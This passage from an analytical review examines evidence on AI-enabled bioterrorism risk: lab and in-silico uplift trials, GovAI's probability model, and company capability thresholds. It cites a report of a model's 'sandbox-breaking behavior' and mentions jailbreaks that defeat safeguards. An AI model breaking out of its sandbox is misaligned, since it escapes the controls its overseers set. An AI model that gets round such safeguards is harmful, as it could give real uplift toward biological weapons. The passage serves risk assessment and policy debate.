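The evidence also became outdated quickly. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that by April 2025 OpenAI had revised its assessment and said its models were approaching "high risk". In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance 2.53-fold in a trial on acquiring biological weapons. This newer evidence counts against the claim that there was no immediate risk, but it does not answer the complaint about the later stages, because Anthropic's trial was also based on text.

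### Epoch's review of company tests

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests for the research organisation Epoch AI. About 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's consisted of questions that a computer could mark. Models had already scored very highly on nearly all the public ones. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions on which expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% in their own specialities.

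Many of the other tests were hard for outsiders to interpret. In one, Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25%, which would be a score of 125%, but it had not published the range of possible scores.

Ho and Berg argued that these tests are more informative when a model fails. A model that can't answer basic virology questions probably won't help anyone make a virus, whereas one that answers them well might or might not. They then considered sceptics' objections that the tests don't account for somatic skill or for the difficulty of getting a suitable laboratory. They accepted both objections in part, but replied that virologists do not seem to rank somatic skill far above other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

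Epoch's and Peppin's reviews largely agree about the quality of the evidence but differ on the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues wanted stronger evidence of risk before governments and companies devoted so much attention to it. In the Epoch review, Ho and Berg thought it reasonable for Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards because it could not rule the risk out.

Both reviews suggested experiments in real laboratories, but Ho and Berg doubted that these would settle the question. A trial might overestimate uplift if its tasks were too easy or if it gave participants a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It might underestimate uplift if it was much shorter than a real attempt or if its participants cared less about succeeding than an attacker would.

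### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such an experiment between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

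The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The staff stated each goal but gave no technical instruction, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the study. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, but none of the funders had authority over the design.

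The trial mainly measured whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that this comparison is weak evidence either way. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have been a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

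Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance. For the three core tasks, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The team had planned for an improvement from 18.8% to 40.4%, a factor of 2.1, which is inside that interval. The results are therefore compatible both with no benefit and with roughly the benefit the team had expected.

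The AI group did better on other measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. These gains could matter to an attacker who has more than eight weeks.

The trial also bears on the dispute about whether beginners need hands-on training. People usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, and the trial's designers had expected novices to find it difficult. Yet 55.3% of those with only the internet succeeded, against 68.8% of those with AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may have partly made up for the lack of a mentor. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that beginners can pick up practical skills without an apprenticeship, but gives less support to their emphasis on words. Participants had much more trouble assembling DNA, and lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle, because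 the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials.

The trial models an attacker closer to Breivik than to Aum, since each participant was an untrained person working without human help. The task comes from modern biology and resembles none of the attacks described so far. But Breivik kept his preparations secret for years and was prepared to kill for his cause, while the participants earned an hourly wage and were not allowed to study at home. They were also given a laboratory and supplies, which he would have had to find. The trial therefore has both of the distortions that Ho and Berg predicted, and nobody knows which is larger.

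A computer-based trial had a very different result with models from the same period. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten with backgrounds outside science answered written questions, and 47 with technical training worked on programming problems. Novices with several AI models to choose from were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, the novices with AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not using their full capabilities.

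The intervals from the two trials, 0.74 to 2.62 and 2.63 to 6.87, don't quite overlap. This is at most suggestive of a gap between knowing how to do something and being able to do it, because one trial counted completed laboratory tasks and the other scored answers, and they used different people and problems. Such a gap would fit the view in Second Thoughts' blog post *Tacit Knowledge* that finding instructions isn't the hard part of making a biological weapon. An on-screen test would also miss any obstacle that involves physical work, including obstacles that have nothing to do with skill.

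### Beyond the unaided novice

Hong and colleagues' result is evidence that a chatbot from mid-2025 could not reliably turn a beginner into a competent virologist in eight weeks. It does not show that beginners are harmless without AI, since five of them completed the core tasks using only the internet, though in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

The trial provides much less evidence about trained people, and it included no virologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts can check advice and use the good parts. A virologist might therefore gain more than a novice from the same model, but also has less to learn. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Somewhat reassuringly,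 according to the same article, biological attacks remain extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been too few attacks to know whether lack of knowledge is what has prevented more.

We also can't infer a team's chances of success from the results of people working alone. Suppose each person has an independent 40% chance of succeeding at each of three tasks. Someone working alone would complete all three about 6% of the time. Three people who all tried every task and kept whatever worked would complete all three about 48% of the time. Real teams would gain less, because people with similar backgrounds tend to fail at the same things. Teams would also face the problems with secrecy and leadership that hampered Aum.

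A state has trained staff, laboratories and years to work in, so whether AI helps an undergraduate grow cells hardly matters to it. The history of the Soviet programme suggests that a more relevant question is whether AI could help one group of specialists take over another group's work, but neither of the 2026 trials measured that.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They mention newer systems, built specifically for biology, that make fewer mistakes in the kind of sequence work where their participants received bad advice. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Better models should reduce failures caused by wrong answers sooner than those caused by a lack of hands-on practice. Any risk estimate that uses the 1.4 figure therefore depends on how many of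 the 2025 failures were of each kind, which the trial did not establish.

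## GovAI's estimate of the risk from lone attackers with a virus

Trials with novices measure how much an AI system helps people do laboratory work. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to know how much that help raises the probability of an epidemic. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, tried to work this out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). His report is the fullest attempt to estimate a probability from the short record of bioterrorism.

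No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic with an engineered virus. GovAI's estimate counts up to five people as a "lone" attacker and defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. It puts the chance of such an attack at 0.15% a year today (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%). The chance would rise to about 1.0% a year (0.15% to 13%) if AI systems passed two thresholds, one for laboratory help and one for help with planning.

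Righetti describes lone attackers with a virus as one narrow pathway and says that other threats, such as anthrax and misuse by states, need separate analysis. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. He accepts that anthrax could kill on a similar scale. A 1993 US government estimate put the deaths from 100 kg sprayed over Washington at between 130,000 and 3 million. But 100 kg is about 20,000 times the amount in the 2001 letters, and he thinks producing it would probably take an organised group. He suggests reading his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given ability.

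### Six numbers and their sources

The model multiplies six numbers for each of three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Official statistics, scaled up from the US |
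| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Surveys of experts and forecasters |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside one | 67% | 33% | 33% | Reference classes, then judgement |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | A few past cases, reference classes, judgement |
| Share of attacks that become epidemics | 20% | 20% | 20% | Judgement after private interviews |
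| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

The last column is a simplification. Righetti says in his appendix that every final value is a subjective judgement, though data or calculations inform several of them.

The *number of people* is the best-supported estimate. He counted American degrees, discounted older graduates whose skills may be out of date, and removed people who could not afford the equipment, which he priced at $10,000 to $100,000. He then multiplied by about four to cover the rest of the world.

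To estimate the *share able to make a virus*, he used influenza as the benchmark for difficulty. He knew of no public experiment on how well non-experts do such work, because the results of the 2025 laboratory trial were not yet out. One earlier estimate, from 12 experts, was 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. He also used a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records of accurate prediction) from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Their answers to related questions implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates.

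Those percentages depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives. As a rough check, he added data on dieters, New Year's resolutions and online courses. He estimated that half of those still working give up each time the effort doubles, so about 8% of the people who put in one month would still be trying after a year. Based on the survey's figures, these people would account for most of the successes among science graduates. AI would therefore add most to the risk if it helped beginners succeed within three to six months, before most people gave up.

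The third number covers everything that could go wrong outside a well-run laboratory, including being stopped by companies that screen DNA orders, being caught by the police and failing to release the virus. The report's summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculations use it as the share who succeed.

It also shows how the choice of reference class can determine the answer. In 10 of 48 recorded cases, or 21%, lone individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one. Plotters injured or killed the US president in 2 of 32 cases since the Second World War, or 6%. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, or 78%. None of these is much like making a virus at home, so Righetti used the success rate for attacks on presidents as a lower bound and the rate for heists as an upper bound. He then raised his estimate for non-experts, because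 those who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable.

He estimated the *share of attacks that become epidemics* by multiplying three probabilities: 40% that a known virus design could cause an epidemic, 50% that the attacker would pick the right one, and 80% that it would then spread. This gives 16%, which he rounded to 20%. He relied on private conversations and a 2016 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and gave the survey little weight because its respondents had split into two camps.

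Estimates of *deaths* can draw on records of natural epidemics since 1600, but a few extreme events have a large effect on the results. Most of the averages he compared were between 1 and 4.5 million deaths, but they fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million when he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people.

### Multiplying the central values

For biology PhDs, the calculation runs as follows:

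- 150,000 people × 20% × 67% = about 20,000 who could make a virus and use it
- 20,000 × 0.3 per million = 0.006 capable attempts a year
- 0.006 × 20% = 0.0012 epidemics a year, or a chance of about 0.12%
- 0.0012 × 2.5 million = about 3,000 deaths a year

The same steps give 0.04% for science graduates and 0.01% for everyone else. The totals are 0.17% and about 4,300 deaths a year, whereas Righetti reports 0.15% and 2,000. His figures are medians from a simulation that ran 100,000 times, each time drawing a random value from the range for each parameter and multiplying the values together.

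The gap in the probability is small and comes largely from rounding. His detailed tables have slightly lower values than the summary, such as 26% instead of 33% for non-experts' success outside the laboratory, and using them gives a total of 0.15%. The match is partly luck, because the median of a sum of skewed quantities is generally not the sum of their medians.

The gap in deaths has a different cause. Righetti gives a range of 0.1 to 10 million deaths per epidemic and assumes a lognormal distribution, whose long tail of high values raises the mean to about 2.7 million, above the median of 1 million. His central value of 2.5 million is close to the mean, so multiplying by it gives a higher answer than the simulation's median.

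The headline figure of 2,000 expected deaths is the median result of the simulation, with a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000. "Expected deaths" normally means the mean, the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. If the results are roughly lognormal, the mean is about 9,000, and a government weighing costs against benefits would normally want that figure. Neither figure describes a typical year, since nearly every year would have no such epidemic.

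### What the AI scenario changes

Righetti defined his two thresholds by tests that a developer could run. An AI system crosses the *laboratory* threshold if, in a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. The mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial fell far short of this, although that trial was shorter and used a harmless virus.

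The *planning* threshold uses the scoring system from RAND's red-team study. It is met if science graduates with help from AI write attack plans that score an average of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory", from judges appointed by the US national security community. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in that study.

In the scenario where AI crosses both thresholds, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (90% interval 1,200 to 305,000). If AI also helped people identify more dangerous viruses, the estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths a year.

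The planning threshold has no visible effect on the estimate, because the share of people who succeed outside the laboratory is the same in both scenarios. Righetti assumed that AI would help people plan, but that those who got that far would on average be less able than the people who manage it unaided today, and that these two effects would roughly cancel out. This is a reasonable guess, but it means the estimated increase in risk comes entirely from two other parameters.

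One of them is laboratory success, which rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. The other is intent. Righetti doubled the share of science graduates and of everyone else who would try, reasoning that more people will attempt something if they know it is more likely to work. He did not change the share of PhDs who would try, although he assumed AI would double their laboratory success rate.

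Multiplying the central values gives a total risk of 1.4% a year for the scenario, compared with 1.05% in the simulation. With intent held at today's level, the same calculation gives 0.8%. Doubling intent, which no test of an AI model would measure, therefore accounts for about 40% of the scenario's risk.

PhDs account for about 70% of the baseline risk, mainly because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack. But in the AI scenario, science graduates account for over 60% of the risk.

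### How many people would try

Righetti counts someone as trying if they spend at least a month in a given year on making a virus to cause mass harm. He considers the number of people who try especially hard to estimate and doubts that further research will narrow the estimate much, although intelligence agencies may have useful private information.

One source is a database of attacks and plots that lists 48 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, 13 of which did not involve toxins. Where the person's education was known, at least half had a degree. The estimate therefore uses six or seven cases among 21 million science graduates over 30 years, or about 0.01 per million a year.

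A second source, compiled by the researcher Rose Hadshar, covers organisations that pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. She judged which of them would have wanted a pandemic virus if one had been feasible to make, and found one strong case and six possible ones. The strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, which Righetti names as an example of a group that his definition of a lone attacker excludes. The other six, which include al-Qaeda and Islamic State, are also groups. This part of the evidence about lone attackers' intent therefore comes from groups, which the model excludes.

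He also compared epidemic terrorism with more common kinds of violence, such as mass shootings and murder-suicides by airline pilots, and assumed it was more than ten times rarer. In another approach, he estimated how many Americans hold beliefs that might justify causing an epidemic, partly from the size of Reddit forums for misanthropes and believers in an apocalypse. He then multiplied that number by the rate at which other extremists turn to violence.

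One comparison seems to contain an error. The appendix counts 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, in an adult population averaging 175 million, and correctly gives a rate of one per 400 million people a year. The main text instead gives 32 per 400 million, rounded to 0.1 per million, which is about 40 times the appendix's figure. The main text treats this comparison as a fair guide to the rate of epidemic terrorism, so the error may have raised the final estimate.

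The appendix ends with an overall rate of one in a billion, but the model uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, 30 times higher. If the model used the appendix's rate and still doubled it in the AI scenario, science graduates would contribute 0.03% a year to the risk instead of 0.9%.

Another check is to apply the model's rates to everyone in the three groups, capable or not. The rates imply two to three attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 in 30 years, nearly all by people who would fail. The database has 13 cases that could even loosely qualify. Righetti's partial answer is that public records miss many cases. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it, at least 30 times the public rate. An estimate of 80 attempts would not be absurd if attempts to make viruses go unrecorded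 as often.

Even a perfect record of past cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. Righetti took the past cases to suggest about two relevant attempts in 30 years. The standard 90% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.4 to 6.3, a nearly eighteenfold range from chance alone. Doubt about whether the cases belong in the class adds further uncertainty.

At such low probabilities, the risk is roughly proportional to the rate of intent. If the true rate were ten times higher, the baseline risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.5%, and the risk in the AI scenario from 1.05% to about 10%. If only the rate for science graduates were ten times higher, the baseline risk would be about three times higher, but the risk in the AI scenario would be six to seven times higher, because science graduates account for most of it. Righetti made a similar point with his own simulations. Expected deaths stayed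 below 10,000 a year when he raised science graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised their rate of intent to one per million, but exceeded 100,000 when he made both changes.

### The review by eleven people

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to check his estimates in March and April 2025. He chose experts whose published work suggested different views, among them Kathleen Vogel, who had written about whether the biological threat was a "phantom menace", and Rocco Casagrande, the owner of Gryphon Scientific. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters based on their answers in the earlier survey. Experts received $1,000 and superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work.

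Participants read a draft of the report and gave a low and a high value for each parameter. They then saw the result their values implied and could give a final estimate that differed from it. After reading a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, they could revise their answers.

| | Righetti | Reviewers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
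| Yearly chance, AI scenario | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The experts' medians are close to Righetti's, but the experts disagreed sharply with one another. For some parameters, one expert's whole range lay above another's. They also expected less from AI than Righetti did, with a median of 350,000 capable people in the AI scenario, about a third of his figure.

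The reviewers had read Righetti's numbers and reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Righetti acknowledges this, describing the review as "trading off providing people with more detailed information against anchoring them" to it.

The survey by Williams and colleagues is a useful comparison because most of its respondents answered without seeing his estimates. They roughly agreed with him about laboratory success. Their answers implied a rate of intent among science graduates about three times his, and the superforecasters who reviewed his draft differed from him by a similar factor. But for PhDs the survey implied a rate of about 10 per million, over 30 times his, and he reports no disagreement among the reviewers nearly that large.

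Anchoring would produce that pattern, but there are other explanations. His reasons may have persuaded the reviewers, and he suspects that some survey respondents misread the question, since two of them gave rates as high as one in a thousand. The difference matters because the survey's rate for PhDs would raise the baseline risk from 0.15% to about 4% a year. Even the higher figure is consistent with history, because if the risk had been 4% a year for the past 30 years, there would still have been about a 30% chance of no such epidemic.

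### Anchoring made visible

In some respects, the model is not anchored on past attacks. Righetti modelled a contagious virus, which no terrorist is known to have used successfully, and based the scale of harm on natural epidemics. A threat modeller who copied past bioterrorism would have looked at anthrax, ricin and salmonella instead, and would have expected few deaths.

GovAI's estimate of intent is still anchored on past cases, because it starts from a handful of them and adjusts by judgement. Using reference classes still requires judgement, since someone has to choose them and decide how closely an assassin or a suicidal pilot resembles a person who wants to start an epidemic. Several classes are still better than one, because the spread between them gives some idea of how much uncertainty the past record leaves.

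The method's main advantage is that readers can see its anchors. An official who called the risk "low but rising" might be relying on Aum Shinrikyo just as heavily without anyone being able to tell. Righetti published his cases, his arithmetic and an online version of the model in which readers can change the assumptions. Outsiders can therefore find the slip over presidential plots, or see that doubling intent accounts for two-fifths of the risk in the AI scenario.

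A published number can become an anchor too. A developer who starts from 1.0% a year and adjusts it slightly for a new model would be anchoring as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did on the wheel of fortune, though 1.0% is a much better starting point than a random number. Future reviews could reduce this problem by asking their own participants for estimates both before and after they read the draft.

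## Company thresholds centred on a lone attacker and a pandemic virus

Righetti modelled a lone attacker with a virus partly because AI could make the most difference to such a person. The leading AI companies start from a similar attacker when they decide how much help a model can give with biological or chemical weapons before it is too much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such thresholds, and all three revised or added to their rules between April and July 2026. Critics argue that the companies have prepared for one kind of attacker with one kind of weapon and neglected more likely ones.

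### The definitions

Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

For CB-2, the weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as Covid-19. The attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With only the AI models of 2023, this team would have needed one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if the team can use it in place of that specialist, from designing the agent to spreading it.

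OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, gives the matching definitions. A model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new biological agent with laboratory equipment and no human help.

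Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in reference scenarios to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". The definition does not describe the scenarios or distinguish known weapons from new ones. In April 2026 DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

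The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 with the AI models of 2023, and DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines are sensible because a developer that compared each new model only with the last one might never notice small increases adding up to a large one.

None of these definitions specifies how many attackers a model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier revision, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly help" is no clearer. Righetti's laboratory threshold, a rise of 10 percentage points in a randomised trial, shows that a company could be more exact.

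Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September, treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, CB-1, but not CB-2. Anthropic found that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2.

### Skilled people with known weapons

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover less skilled attackers making known weapons and more skilled attackers making new ones. Neither company has a threshold for skilled people making known weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo's chemical programme and the Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk did. OpenAI's lowest tier, below High, includes models that give experts minor help or lower the barriers they face.

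This gap matters less than it seems, because safeguards aimed at novices, such as classifiers that block dangerous questions, also restrict experts. But the gap could delay those safeguards if a model helps experts before it helps novices, which is plausible because experts can better check its advice.

Companies also let some scientists past the safeguards. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how this works for the models Anthropic released that November. Fable 5.2, the widely available model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply through a verification programme to use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model but looser safeguards.

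Without some arrangement like this, biologists would lose a useful tool. But it protects better against novices than against insiders. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, was a government biodefence researcher, and a laboratory like his might well qualify for access. There is already some evidence of possible misuse by skilled people. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", though that wording leaves open what they intended.

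### Theft, states and the historical record

The attacker a company plans for also affects how closely it guards the model itself. DeepMind recommends a moderate level of security for models that reach its critical level for these weapons, partly because it thinks the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

Anthropic used a similar argument in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Its threat model involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Both arguments are sound for a novice attacker but weaker for a state, which could steal a model, though a state with its own specialists would also need the model less.

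States used to have a more prominent place in Anthropic's rules. In March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. By early 2026, the wording referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In May, Anthropic replaced that wording with the present test about world-leading specialists and called the change a clarification.

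The policy still mentions users backed by leading states, but under a separate threshold for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic lists weapons development among the example fields, but for now it evaluates models against this threshold only on AI research.

When DeepMind judges whether its safeguards are adequate, it may also consider "the historical incidence and severity of related events", and it may accept weaker safeguards if the data suggest that few people attempt the misuse. This is reasonable for common crimes, where a low count is informative, but risky for rare catastrophes, because 30 years without an engineered epidemic are compatible with a fairly high yearly probability of one.

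### Amodei on motive and ability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the fullest argument for worrying about lone attackers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He builds on a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy gave 25 years earlier. Amodei argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the risk from individuals stays fairly low while only a few highly trained people have the ability.

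Amodei adds that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill at random. He gives as exceptions Ivins, Aum Shinrikyo and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

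He fears that AI will break this correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" a virologist's abilities without the training or temperament. He describes a model guiding an average person through weeks or months of work and helping to fix problems, much as technical support would. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

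A made-up example shows the effect of the correlation. In a population of 100 million, 10,000 people have the necessary skill. One in ten million of the skilled people wants to cause mass death, compared with one in a million of everyone else. The expected number of people with both skill and motive is 0.001. If AI gives the skill to 1% of the population, the number of skilled people rises a hundredfold, but the expected number with both skill and motive rises about a thousandfold, to roughly one.

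If skilled people were instead ten times *more* likely than others to want mass death, the expected number would start at 0.1 and rise only about elevenfold. Righetti's model is closer to this version, because he assumed that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack. Two of the main accounts of the lone attacker therefore differ on whether skill and motive go together, and there are too few cases to tell which is right.

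Amodei's three exceptions don't settle the question either. He writes that none of these attackers used a contagious agent because making or obtaining one was beyond even them. That may be true of Aum, which was an organisation rather than a loner. But Kaczynski sent bombs to people he had chosen, which suggests he wanted particular victims rather than an epidemic. Ivins used a bacterium he worked with professionally. Lack of interest would explain those two cases at least as well as lack of ability.

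Amodei answers several objections from sceptics, including the claim that all the information a model could give an attacker is already on Google. He thinks the best objection is that the unskilled attackers who would gain most from AI may not choose biology, because they could infect themselves, cannot easily select their victims and may prefer a method that suits a military fantasy. Even with help from a model, they may lack the patience for months of work. Righetti's estimate of how quickly people give up supports this last point.

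Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because a loner's motives can change for any reason or none, and one person with a very rare motive is enough. He adds that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, are often willing to spend a great deal of time and effort. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

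The reply is convincing as a reason not to rely on attackers' lack of interest, but less so as a reason to concentrate on lone attackers. Breivik shows that a lone attacker can be patient, but Amodei's example of persistence is an organised group with money and a leadership. Such groups could also divide up the work, which would make the need for patience less of an obstacle.

### Hersman and Nelson's criticism

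Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, argue that the field is "overly focused" on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson is a biosecurity specialist. They don't dismiss the danger of a pandemic, and their essay opens with Rocco Casagrande, later one of Righetti's reviewers, taking a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe.

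They object that states and terrorist groups get much less attention than individuals. They also think a pandemic virus is a poor proxy for other weapons, because making sarin, for instance, involves entirely different technical steps. A model that cannot help with a virus might still help with a nerve agent, a home-made bomb or a germ that doesn't spread between people, so each needs its own tests.

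They also suggest that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Companies that watch only for the worst case would miss these early warnings.

Hersman and Nelson also doubt that companies could correct the imbalance alone, because companies lack classified intelligence about states and terrorists. Governments lack the companies' knowledge of their own models and data on suspicious users. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which people with security clearances from both sides would work together.

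Hersman and Nelson are in effect asking companies to give past attacks more weight, whereas the usual worry is that threat models rely on them too much. Terrorists have often used explosives and sometimes chemicals, but none is known to have succeeded with a contagious virus. An imagined scenario can anchor people's judgement as firmly as a past attack, particularly when somebody has brought test tubes into the room to illustrate it.

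### What the companies test

The table below compares the current definitions with tests that the companies described in 2025. The lists of tests come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the non-profit's survey of AI companies' safety practices. The companies may have added tests since then.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
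| Attacker at the lower threshold | Person or group with basic technical training | Novice with a basic relevant background | Low to medium resourced actors |
| Attacker at the higher threshold | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Expert, or an AI system working without people | Low to medium resourced actors |
| Weapons in the definitions | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
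| Weapons in the 2025 tests | Biological | Biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Separate chemical tests | None named | None named | Yes |
| Separate explosives tests | None named | None named | None named |
| Separate state-backed tests | Possibly one | None named | None named |

The criticism is strongest on chemical weapons. None of the ten entries on Anthropic's list for Claude Opus 4 was explicitly chemical. They included virology questions, a trial on acquiring biological weapons and a test of evading the companies that screen DNA orders. OpenAI's list included troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and outside tests of virology and molecular biology. The company says it prioritises biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe. DeepMind's tests, by contrast, covered all four classes of weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute.

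Anthropic's definition of CB-2 leans towards pandemics too. It mentions chemical weapons, but requires consequences comparable to those of Covid-19, which killed millions of people. It is hard to see how a small team could kill that many people with a chemical weapon, so in practice the threshold is almost entirely biological.

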